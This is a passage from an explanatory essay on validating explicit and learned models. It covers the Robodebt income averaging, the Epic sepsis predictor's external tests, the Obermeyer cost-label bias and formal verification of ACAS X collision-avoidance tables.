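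Regulators had set very few of these values when the presentation appeared. It mentions a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which corresponds to the 94-metre row in the table. Later guidance from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose values for a given situation and validate the choice.

IEEE's working group states that the standard doesn't cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. The standard's required assumptions also concern only other road users. In the RSS example, raising a_min, which describes the developer's own car, from 4 to 6 m/s² halved the safe distance. A developer could therefore state every required assumption and still have the wrong value for a_min, the most influential number in the formula.

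### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a single written assumption can do. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used this automated process to recover welfare benefits from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later investigated it. The system was model-driven because people wrote its rules instead of training it on data. The assumption was that people receive their income in equal instalments.

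The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people the inquiry had referred to it, describes the procedure. The department took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the fortnights of the year. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that the report was correct, and it demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so.

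Consider a woman who earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and then loses her job. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Her average is

13,000 / 26 = A$500 a fortnight,

so the program finds A$500 of apparently unreported income in each fortnight on benefits, or A$6,500 in total. Suppose, as a simplified rule, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. She then seems to owe 0.5 × 400 × 13 = A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

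The code in this example contains no error. If the specification requires dividing by 26 and comparing, a tester will find that the program does so. A made-up test case with wages of A$500 in all 26 fortnights would also pass, because averaging gives the right answer for anyone with a steady income.

Very few of the people affected had a stable income. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the inquiry and reported the results on Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, income was stable over the whole year for less than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment payment, and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for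 half of the tax year and studied for the other half.

According to extracts from the inquiry's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department had previously averaged incomes only in limited circumstances, and the recipient had often agreed that the average reflected their actual earnings. In those cases, somebody checked the assumption for each person. Robodebt removed that check and averaged automatically whenever a recipient didn't supply other information that the department accepted.

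Inviting people to correct the figures was meant to catch mistakes, but this safeguard assumed that people would respond and could still show what they had earned up to five years earlier. Nobody had told them at the time that they would need to show this.

The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 didn't explicitly mention averaging, and it stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The excerpts published by Self Employed Australia also describe a pilot whose results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The scheme went ahead anyway, and the government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

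The Royal Commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, gave inaccurate results and did not comply with social security law. Robodebt is therefore clear evidence that correct code can contain a badly wrong assumption, but much weaker evidence that such assumptions are hard to find, because government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme. Some of those who could have stopped the scheme lacked information that others already had.

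Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations are about making assumptions visible. It recommends that the departments document the basis for the assumptions behind measures of this kind, including their data sources, and give this documentation to the finance department so that it can test the assumptions. It also recommends making the rules and algorithms for automated decisions available to independent experts. Services Australia, which now runs these payments, reports that the government has accepted the recommendations outright or in principle.

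### Whether a model of an open system can be valid

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in 1994 that nobody can show that a numerical model of a natural system is true. Their paper, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, was about models such as the groundwater models that governments use to decide where to bury nuclear waste. The argument applies to any open system, meaning one that outside influences can affect in ways the model doesn't include.

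Its first part is a point of logic. A true model makes correct predictions, but a false model can make them too, so correct predictions don't show that a model is true. In the tuned brake example, two wrong numbers together gave exactly the right stopping distance at 20 m/s.

The second part concerns what modellers can't observe. A groundwater model needs values for rock that nobody has drilled into, so modellers fill the gaps with inference and further assumptions. When a prediction fails, they often can't tell whether the theory or one of these additions is wrong. A successful prediction supports the model only under the conditions tested, which may change in an open system. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that agreement with observations can support a model to varying degrees but can never establish that it is true.

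Engineers can accept all this and still validate models, because they usually mean something more modest by "valid". Sargent, who wrote widely used guides to validating simulations, adopts a definition under which a model is valid if it is accurate enough for its intended application, within a stated domain. The engineer's brake model is valid if it predicts stopping distances to within 2 metres on dry roads, up to some top speed, even if its theory of friction isn't true.

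ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices, bases the amount of evidence a model needs on how it will be used. Developers state the question the model will help answer and the role it will play, then consider how heavily the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation of artificial heart valves needs less evidence if it is used to choose three designs to test in the laboratory than if it replaces the laboratory tests.

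This approach fits Robodebt well. Comparing a person's yearly earnings with what that person reported may be a reasonable way to choose whose records to examine, because a mistake wastes only some staff time. Using the average to prove a debt requires it to be accurate for every fortnight. The calculation was the same in both cases, so nobody can judge whether averaging is valid without first stating its use.

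The engineers' definition seems right for most decisions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone still has to describe the domain, and a description such as "dry roads" leaves out conditions that nobody thought of. How much this matters depends on how soon errors are discovered. Drivers brake every day, so errors in a braking model will show up fairly quickly. The caution of Oreskes and colleagues is much more warranted for a model of a waste site over 10,000 years, where errors could go unnoticed for far longer.

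### Testing the assumptions

An assumption register lists every assumption in the model. For each one, it should record the source, which results depend on it, what happens if it is false and how to check it. For example, the entry for the brake's deceleration of 8 m/s² might record that the figure came from a dry test track in July, and that the car can hit the obstacle in the rain. Much of the register's value comes from having to fill in the source, since an entry such as "copied from the last project" shows that the assumption may need checking.

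A register contains only the assumptions its writers thought of. They can find more by checking what each step of a proof depends on, which is how a reader would find that RSS needs a_min to be smaller than a_max. A theorem prover does this more reliably because it rejects a proof with a missing premise. But it finds only the premises that the proof depends on. If a model treats every road as flat, the prover will accept the proof even if nobody has listed flat roads as an assumption.

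Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions deserve the most attention. The analyst changes one value at a time and records how much the result moves. In the 83-metre example, making each parameter 10% less favourable has the following effects:

- Weaker braking by the car behind adds 13.8 metres.
- Harder braking by the car ahead adds 5.1 metres.
- A longer response time adds 2.8 metres.
- Faster acceleration during the response adds 1.2 metres.

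A team with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on measuring its own car's brakes in poor conditions. Changing all four values together adds 23.3 metres, slightly more than the sum of the separate effects. In other models, the combined effect can be much larger than the sum, so it is worth checking.

This method can't vary a factor that the model leaves out. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s², and the safe distance rises from 83 to 97 metres. The effect is as large as that of a 10% error in the rear car's brakes, but the formula has no term for slope. The analysis will miss the problem unless whoever chose the braking values allowed for hills.

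A result that stays the same when an input changes can also be a warning. In the Robodebt example, the analyst could keep the yearly total at A$13,000 and vary when the woman earned it. If she earned it all before claiming, she left nothing unreported. If she earned it all while claiming and reported none of it, she left A$13,000 unreported. The program calculates A$6,500 in unreported income regardless of the timing. An official who tried this would have seen that the program ignored when she earned the money, which determined whether she had a debt.

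Having a second team rebuild the model independently can expose choices that the first team no longer notices. The second team is told the system's purpose but doesn't see the existing model. The two teams run both models on the same cases and investigate every disagreement. A team calculating benefits from the text of the law would have needed earnings for each fortnight, and its results would have differed from Robodebt's for casual workers whose earnings varied between fortnights. The method is expensive, and it won't find assumptions that both teams share. For example, two teams of engineers who learned from the same textbooks may both treat the road as flat.

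Of these methods, only comparison with field data adds new facts about the world. It works best if the team decides beforehand how large a difference it will accept, and uses data that was not used for tuning. For the tuned brake, a test at 40 m/s would have revealed the error, while a second test at 20 m/s would only have shown the same agreement again.

Teams can test a model's individual assumptions against data, as well as its final output, and testing the assumptions is often much easier. If 3,000 measurements on the relevant roads all showed braking of at least 4 m/s², the 3/n rule would imply that braking is weaker than that in at most about one stop in 1,000. These measurements are easier to collect than data on near-collisions because cars brake constantly and sensors record it. They also show how close each stop came to the 4 m/s² limit, which a count of collisions doesn't.

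Whiteford's analysis was a check of this kind. It compared the assumption of steady income with Department of Social Services records of what people earned. The records went back to 2010–11, several years before the scheme began, so officials could probably have made a similar comparison before sending any letters.

### When written assumptions are harder to find

The examples here only partly support the second half of the thesis, that modelling choices hide assumptions. A written assumption appears in a formula or rule, usually under a name. Anyone who reads the RSS formula can see that it depends on how hard the car in front brakes, and can then measure braking. A learned driving policy may depend on the same thing, but no single number in the network represents it, so a checker would have to infer it from the network's behaviour or from the recordings. Kroll and Berzins point out that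 the origins of data can be examined, but the history of averaging shows that this is also true of a rule's origins.

The thesis is much stronger for things the modellers left out. An explicit model contains only what its modellers put in, whereas recordings also contain things nobody thought about. If a team records driving in a hilly city, its data will include drivers who brake earlier downhill, even if no one on the team has considered slopes. A network trained on these data may learn to do the same, but an engineer's formula will not include slopes until the engineer thinks of them. This advantage disappears if the team records only on flat roads, and a dataset also brings assumptions of its own.

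A model's size also affects how easily people can check its assumptions. People can read the four parameters of the following-distance rule in a minute and argue about each one. A traffic simulation may have hundreds of parameters that engineers adjusted together until the output looked right, leaving many values that no longer describe anything anyone could measure separately. A checker would learn little more from reading such a model than from reading the weights of a neural network.

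Finally, only people who are allowed to read a written assumption can find it easily. Robodebt's central rule was simple enough for a newspaper reader to understand, but the paper that went to ministers left it out. An outsider who can't see the rules has to treat even a simple model-driven system as a black box, and can discover its assumptions only by comparing its decisions with cases where the right answer is known.

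## Validating a learned system against the world

A checker can test a learned system by comparing its outputs with what actually happens. She doesn't have to identify its assumptions first, as she would to test the assumptions in an explicit model. For example, a hospital might use a learned program to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without a theory of how infection damages organs, the checker can record the program's scores and later count how many of the high-scoring patients developed sepsis.

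Training a predictor on past cases takes thousands of cases with known outcomes, so engineers have data to check its predictions against from the start. They can also check an explicit model against outcomes, for example by measuring stopping distances, but the model can go into service before anyone has collected that data.

This advantage depends on trustworthy records of what happened and on future cases resembling the recorded ones. A sepsis predictor that hundreds of American hospitals adopted had problems with both.

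### From the developer's records to another hospital

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released the predictor in 2018. It is a logistic regression, or weighted sum of a patient's features, that updates each patient's score every 15 minutes.

Developers usually begin with a held-out test, which takes little effort because the records already exist. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

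The test is harder if the test patients are more recent than the training patients. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an earlier predictor, built from emergency visits in 2006–2008 and tested on 93,733 visits in 2009 and 2010, during the H1N1 flu pandemic. It caught 76.4% of septic patients, just short of the 80% target. It also raised false alarms for 4.7% of the others, or about ten a day, within the developers' limit of 15. A learned system can therefore keep working when conditions change, but testing it on one hospital's later patients doesn't show how well it would work at other hospitals.

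Finding out whether a learned predictor works at a new site requires testing it there. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's predictor on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of only 0.63. The predictor raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught 33% of the cases, compared with the roughly 18% that would have been caught by giving alerts to a random 18% of patients.

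*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), traces the gap to the labels, the recorded answers a learned system trains on. Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ. It had also dated the start of sepsis from when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A program that raised an alert whenever a doctor ordered antibiotics would agree closely with such labels but would not help anyone. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already acted.

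Their test changed the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the treatment of late alerts at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition with little clinical value.

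Later tests suggest that the model's performance depends on the hospital. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of this version found AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will perform well at another.

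In 2022, Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and which hospitals can train further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table shows the new version's results with each site's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

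| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Patients without sepsis who get no alert | Alerted patients who have sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The second version largely held up in use, but one hospital still can't copy another's settings. Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the cases that Michigan catches with a threshold of 14. The 60% figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases the alerts caught at Michigan, because it excludes the 30% that began in the first hour, before a blood count was available. The predictor gives no reliable score without a blood count. With those cases included, the alerts caught about 42%.

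By Epic's count, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Silent running and controlled trials

Before a hospital acts on a predictor's scores, it can run the predictor silently, calculating scores for current patients but hiding the scores from staff. This tests the predictor on live data, with the gaps and delays of real records, without affecting how staff treat patients.

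In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They trained it on local records from early 2023 and ran it silently on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. They found no decline in accuracy over those months.

They also compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 for the definition that hospitals use in quality reports, 0.89 for the one common in research, and 0.85 for one designed for public health statistics. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. Anyone comparing predictions with outcomes must first decide which patients had sepsis, and that decision requires some theory of the disease.

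Easy cases can also raise an average. Under the research definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis. Ranking these people below seriously ill patients is fairly easy.

Silent running can't show whether alerts help anyone, because nobody sees them. Staff might ignore the alerts, or might already have acted before an alert arrives. To find out, researchers can run a controlled trial in which they randomly assign which patients or wards get the alerts, then compare how the patients fare.

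Trials of this kind have to be large. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues died in hospital. If alerts reduced this to 9%, a trial would need about 27,000 sepsis patients, split equally between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the standard formula. The four health systems in the study recorded 7,401. The study wasn't designed to measure an effect on deaths, and Wong and colleagues call for research on this.

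Even a successful trial shows only that the predictor, the staff and their procedures worked well together at the hospitals in the trial. A hospital with too few nurses to follow up on the predictor's alerts might see no benefit.

### Monitoring after release

Once staff can see the alerts, the predictor affects the records used to judge it. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which can make a false alarm look like a success. Early treatment can also prevent the organ damage that the definition requires, so that a useful alert looks like a false alarm. If staff and the predictor both miss a case, the patient never gets the treatment that the definition requires, so the case isn't counted as missed.

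Wong and colleagues checked for this distortion by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found them about the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but the old version had already been triggering alerts at these hospitals, so the earlier records may be distorted too. The silent run at Mass General Brigham is better evidence because alerts couldn't have influenced anyone. The AUC there was 0.89, within the range at the four systems, so the distortion is probably modest.

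Monitoring should also detect changes in the world. Let x stand for a patient's features and y for the outcome. Training data are a sample from some joint distribution P(x, y), and this can change in several ways:

- The mix of patients, P(x), changes when a hospital opens a cancer ward.
- The frequency of the disease, P(y), changes during an epidemic.
- The risk for a given kind of patient, P(y | x), changes when doctors treat that kind of patient differently.

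A program can detect a new mix of patients immediately by comparing their features with the training data. A change in risk among patients with the same features is much harder to detect. Suppose a hospital stopped sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. More of them would die, but their records on arrival would look the same. A predictor that had learned to associate asthma with low risk would therefore give them the same scores. Only tracking outcomes would reveal the change, after patients had already been harmed.

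### The same accuracy with a rarer disease

A change in how common a disease is can make a predictor much less useful without affecting its AUC. Suppose a predictor has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of patients with the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it doesn't flag 90% of patients without it. If a fraction p of patients have the disease, the share of flagged patients who have it, called the positive predictive value, is

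0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

Out of 1,000 patients at a hospital where 10% have the disease, the predictor flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of its alerts are correct. At a hospital where 1% have the disease, it flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of its 108 alerts are correct, or about 8%.

In the four-system results, for example, the predictor distinguished septic from non-septic patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, and it raised fewer false alarms per non-septic patient. Yet an alert at MetroHealth was less likely to be correct (20% against 26%), because sepsis was less than a third as common there. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of its alerts would have been correct.

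If the predictor gives probabilities, a hospital can correct them for a known change in how common the disease is. When 10% of patients have the disease, the odds that a random patient has it are 1 to 9. At 1%, they are 1 to 99, which is 11 times lower, so the hospital must divide every patient's predicted odds by 11. A patient whose score was 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, now has odds of 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. This correction works only if sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, which is unlikely if the new hospital treats far more people with cancer.

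This arithmetic does not depend on how the predictor was made. If doctors had written a rule with the same sensitivity and specificity, its alerts would have become less reliable by the same amount.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Epic's labels were at least meant to record sepsis. In another well-known case, developers trained a system to predict something quite different from what its users needed.

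Many American health systems use commercial predictors to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used predictor with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

The developers had trained the system to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, without using race as an input. It predicted costs well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted costs, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

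The reason is that health systems spend an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates Black patients' illness, and a more accurate one would not help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that closing the gap in health would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

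To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three predictors in the same way on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up. Each predictor also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so ordinary accuracy measures would have shown little sign of this difference.

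Human review corrected very little. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of those who joined were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Together they tried a new label that combined health with cost and left the rest of the training process unchanged. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84%. As of 2019, they were planning to build such improvements into a later version.

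### Assumptions in the data

In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research, standards and regulation, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that learned systems have replaced explicit assumptions with implicit ones. Assumptions about the task are now in the training data and the architecture, the fixed structure of the function that training adjusts. Assumptions about where people will use the system are in the test data. They conclude that verification and validation must also change to rely on data.

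Each of these places can contain assumptions that are easy to overlook. A team that records only volunteer drivers assumes that other people drive as they do. If it bases labels on cost, it assumes that spending follows need. If it uses a plain weighted sum, a very simple architecture, it assumes that a fast heartbeat adds the same amount to every patient's score, whatever else is wrong with them. A team whose test set has few drives in snow assumes that customers will rarely drive in it.

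Ullrich and colleagues recommend a cycle of exploring, observing and mitigating. A team runs the system in varied conditions to find where it does badly, then either rules those conditions out or changes the system. During operation, a detector compares incoming data with the training data, so that a car trained in dry weather can respond safely when its camera images differ from those it was trained on. The example of the asthma patients suggests that such a detector will miss changes that leave the inputs looking the same.

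Since nobody can safely explore hazards on a public road, Ullrich and colleagues suggest starting in simulation and moving gradually to real vehicles. But many simulators are explicit models, and they acknowledge that these may differ from reality. Their proposal is more a research programme than a tested method. They leave the exact definition to future work and say that the effects of biased or shifting data on safety are still unclear.

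Fine-tuning, like other retraining, makes earlier validation obsolete, and their warning about it applies directly to hospitals. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had fine-tuned Epic's predictor on their own records, so Wong and colleagues in effect tested four different predictors and could not assess the version Epic supplies. A hospital that fine-tunes a predictor itself also has to validate the result.

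### Which failures come from learning

One way to tell whether learning caused a failure is to ask whether a hand-written rule for the same job would have failed too. Many of the problems described here would have affected either kind of system. A rule that offers help to the patients with the highest expected costs is just as unfair when a person writes it, and Robodebt's averaging was wrong even though it involved no machine learning. Hand-written rules also produce more false alarms per correct alert when a disease becomes rarer, and their alerts can influence the records in the same way.

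Some failures do come from learning. A predictor can learn practices specific to the hospitals that supplied its data, such as when their doctors order tests. An expert who writes a rule from medical knowledge has little reason to include such practices. The rule also stays the same when a new hospital adopts it, whereas fine-tuning changes a predictor.

Training also needs a recorded answer for every past case, which encourages developers to use convenient labels. Insurance claims contain exact costs for millions of patients, but no single number for how much help each patient needs. The choice of label is a modelling assumption, usually a short one that people can read if the developer publishes it.

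When a learned system fails, it can be hard to tell whether the data or the program is at fault. *A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* suggests first training the system on data from something well understood, such as a simulated water network, where the right answers are known. If it succeeds there but fails on real data, the real data are the most likely cause. This narrows the search, but a design that works for a water network could still be wrong for other kinds of data, such as data about patients.

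The medical cases give some support to the claim that learned systems are easier to validate. Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the scores from Epic's first predictor with hospital records and found that it performed badly, without having to judge its weights. Explaining the failure also required knowing how Epic had defined its labels. Similarly, Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the bias in the predictor they studied because they knew what it had been trained to predict, which outside researchers rarely know.

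These checks were possible because hospitals treat many patients and usually learn within days or months what happened to them. A comparison with outcomes is limited by the 3/n bound where failures are rare, and comes too late to be useful where outcomes take decades to appear. Where neither problem arises, a checker could compare an explicit model with the same outcomes just as easily. Learned systems are easier to validate mainly because their developers had to collect outcomes to train them, and this helps only if those outcomes are the ones that matter to the system's users.

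## Aircraft collision avoidance built both ways

Few systems exist in both a model-driven and a learned version, but the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to prevent mid-air collisions, comes close. Engineers calculated tables of advice from an explicit model of flight, and researchers then trained neural networks to imitate one of the tables. Separate teams have searched both versions for dangerous advice.

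The comparison is imperfect because the main proofs about a table concern the version for large passenger aircraft, which advises pilots to climb or descend. The networks imitate a table from ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which advises turning left or right. Both tables come from the same method. All the teams worked on development versions or research prototypes rather than certified equipment, and the standardized version of ACAS Xu uses large lookup tables.

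### From a model of flight to a table of advice

Large airliners carry an older system called TCAS. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) credits TCAS with substantially reducing the risk of mid-air collisions but calls its logic difficult to modify. The engineers behind ACAS X instead wrote a model of encounters between aircraft and had a computer work out the advice.

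The model is a Markov decision process, which has four parts: states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and costs. In ACAS Xu, a state consists of seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
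- the previous advisory

There are five actions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. A near-collision carries a very large penalty. An advisory also carries a small penalty, because pilots would stop trusting a system that kept interrupting them.

Let c(s, a) be the immediate cost of action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that state s′ comes next. The total expected cost C(s, a) is then

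C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states and the minimum over the actions available there. Dynamic programming solves this equation by starting at the end of an encounter and working backwards.

As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft flies a few levels above an intruder, and they collide if they are on the same level when they pass. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays on its level with probability 1/2 and moves up or down one level with probability 1/4 each. If the system advises a climb, the aircraft moves up one level. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for an advisory.

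One step before the aircraft pass, with one level between them, staying silent carries a penalty of 1/4 × 1,000 = 250 and advising a climb carries a penalty of 1, so the table entry is "climb". If they are two levels apart at that step, there is no danger and the entry is "silent". Two steps before they pass, with two levels between them, the entry is also "silent", because the penalty for silence is only 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 when a later advisory can still prevent a collision.

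Now suppose that pilots follow only half of all advisories. One step before passing, with one level between the aircraft, the expected penalty for advising a climb is 1 + 1/2 × 250 = 126. Two steps before passing, with two levels between them, the expected penalty is 1/4 × 126 = 31.5 for staying silent and 1 + 1/2 × 31.5 = 16.75 for advising a climb immediately, so the entry changes to "climb". If real pilots respond half the time, the first table leads to a collision in 1 of 32 such encounters, although the calculation behind it gives a probability of zero. The second table reduces the risk to 1 in 64.

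In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer explain that engineers had optimized earlier logic for pilots who respond to every alert in the same predictable way, and that the system can be less safe when pilots respond differently. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) write that noisy sensors and variations in how aircraft move also make the system hard to design.

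The table has other assumptions built in. The seven quantities leave out air traffic control instructions and the intruder pilot's intentions. The ratio of the penalty for a near-collision to the penalty for an alert sets how many unnecessary alerts are worth one avoided near-collision. The table has entries only at grid points, so the system must use nearby entries for states in between.

*ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes the family as using machine learning. The table is still model-driven because its advice comes from an explicit model of encounters.

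### Checking the table against a theorem

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) checked the tables for passenger aircraft. The tables were too complicated to verify directly, so they first worked out, for each advisory, a safe region of positions and speeds in which following the advisory prevents every near-collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then compared the tables' advice with these regions.

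The advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" shows what a safe region involves. Its target rate is 25 feet per second, and the researchers assume that the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 ft/s². Once it starts accelerating, the aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach the target rate, gains 39 feet in that time, and has climbed 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. If two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, the advisory must therefore come at least 10.6 seconds before they are within 500 feet horizontally. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, they are then about 8,900 feet apart. The proof also covers pilots who start to descend during the 5-second delay, which requires an earlier warning.

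Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that if the system issues each advisory only within that advisory's safe region, no near-collision can happen in their model, however many advisories it issues in a row. They then checked the tables of a development version called run 13, which has a grid of 648 billion states. The check took about 8 days on 480 processor cores.

In about 15 billion states, the table gave advice outside its safe region even though other advice would have been inside. The designers considered many of these cases false alarms, because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows. Seshia and colleagues predict similar trouble for AI systems in general when an environment model allows too many possibilities, because the check then produces so many spurious bug reports that it is useless in practice.

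The researchers therefore proved a second theorem, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. This reduced the number of conflicts to between 32 million and 899 million, or at most 0.14% of the grid. Both figures come from the same table and assume the same pilot delays. The 28-fold difference in apparent faults comes only from the assumed limit on the pilot's unrequested vertical acceleration, which is almost zero for the lower figure and half the acceleration due to gravity for the higher.

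One conflict with the first theorem looks like a real fault. An aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 600 feet above it was descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They were closing at 200 feet per second and would pass in 20 seconds. At those rates, the aircraft would climb 660 feet and the intruder would descend 500, so the aircraft would pass 560 feet above the intruder. But the table advised the aircraft not to climb. If the pilot levelled off at once, the aircraft would gain only about 70 feet and pass within roughly 30 feet of the intruder's height.

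A later advisory could still prevent this near-collision, but the aircraft would have been safe without any advice. The designers had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and were correcting it in a later version.

A conflict with the second theorem was more serious because no later advisory could correct it. Both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and descending faster, at 3,000 feet per minute. The advisory in the table was for the lower aircraft to maintain its descent at 2,000 feet per minute. Even at 2,500 feet per minute, the strongest descent the system can advise, the intruder would keep catching up. An advisory to climb would have avoided the near-collision.

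The proof also simplifies the problem by assuming that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, and the system knows every position and speed exactly. Jeannin and colleagues note that real aircraft at high vertical rates may be more likely to level off. They checked the advice only at grid points, so they call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. Their conditions are also stricter than necessary, so breaking one doesn't prove that a near-collision would happen.

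### Squeezing the table into networks

The networks solved a storage problem. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from an ACAS Xu table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores changed smoothly made it 180 times smaller. The smaller table still had five scores for each of 120 million grid points, which took up 2.4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per score. That was too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The researchers wanted something under 120 megabytes.

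The researchers trained a network to take the seven quantities and return the five scores. Its parameters, about 600,000 in all, take up 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the size of the table. The best two advisories often have similar scores, so a tiny error can put them in the wrong order. In an early comparison, a network trained with an ordinary measure of error reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. They therefore increased the penalty for errors that could change the order, which raised the figure to 90–94%.

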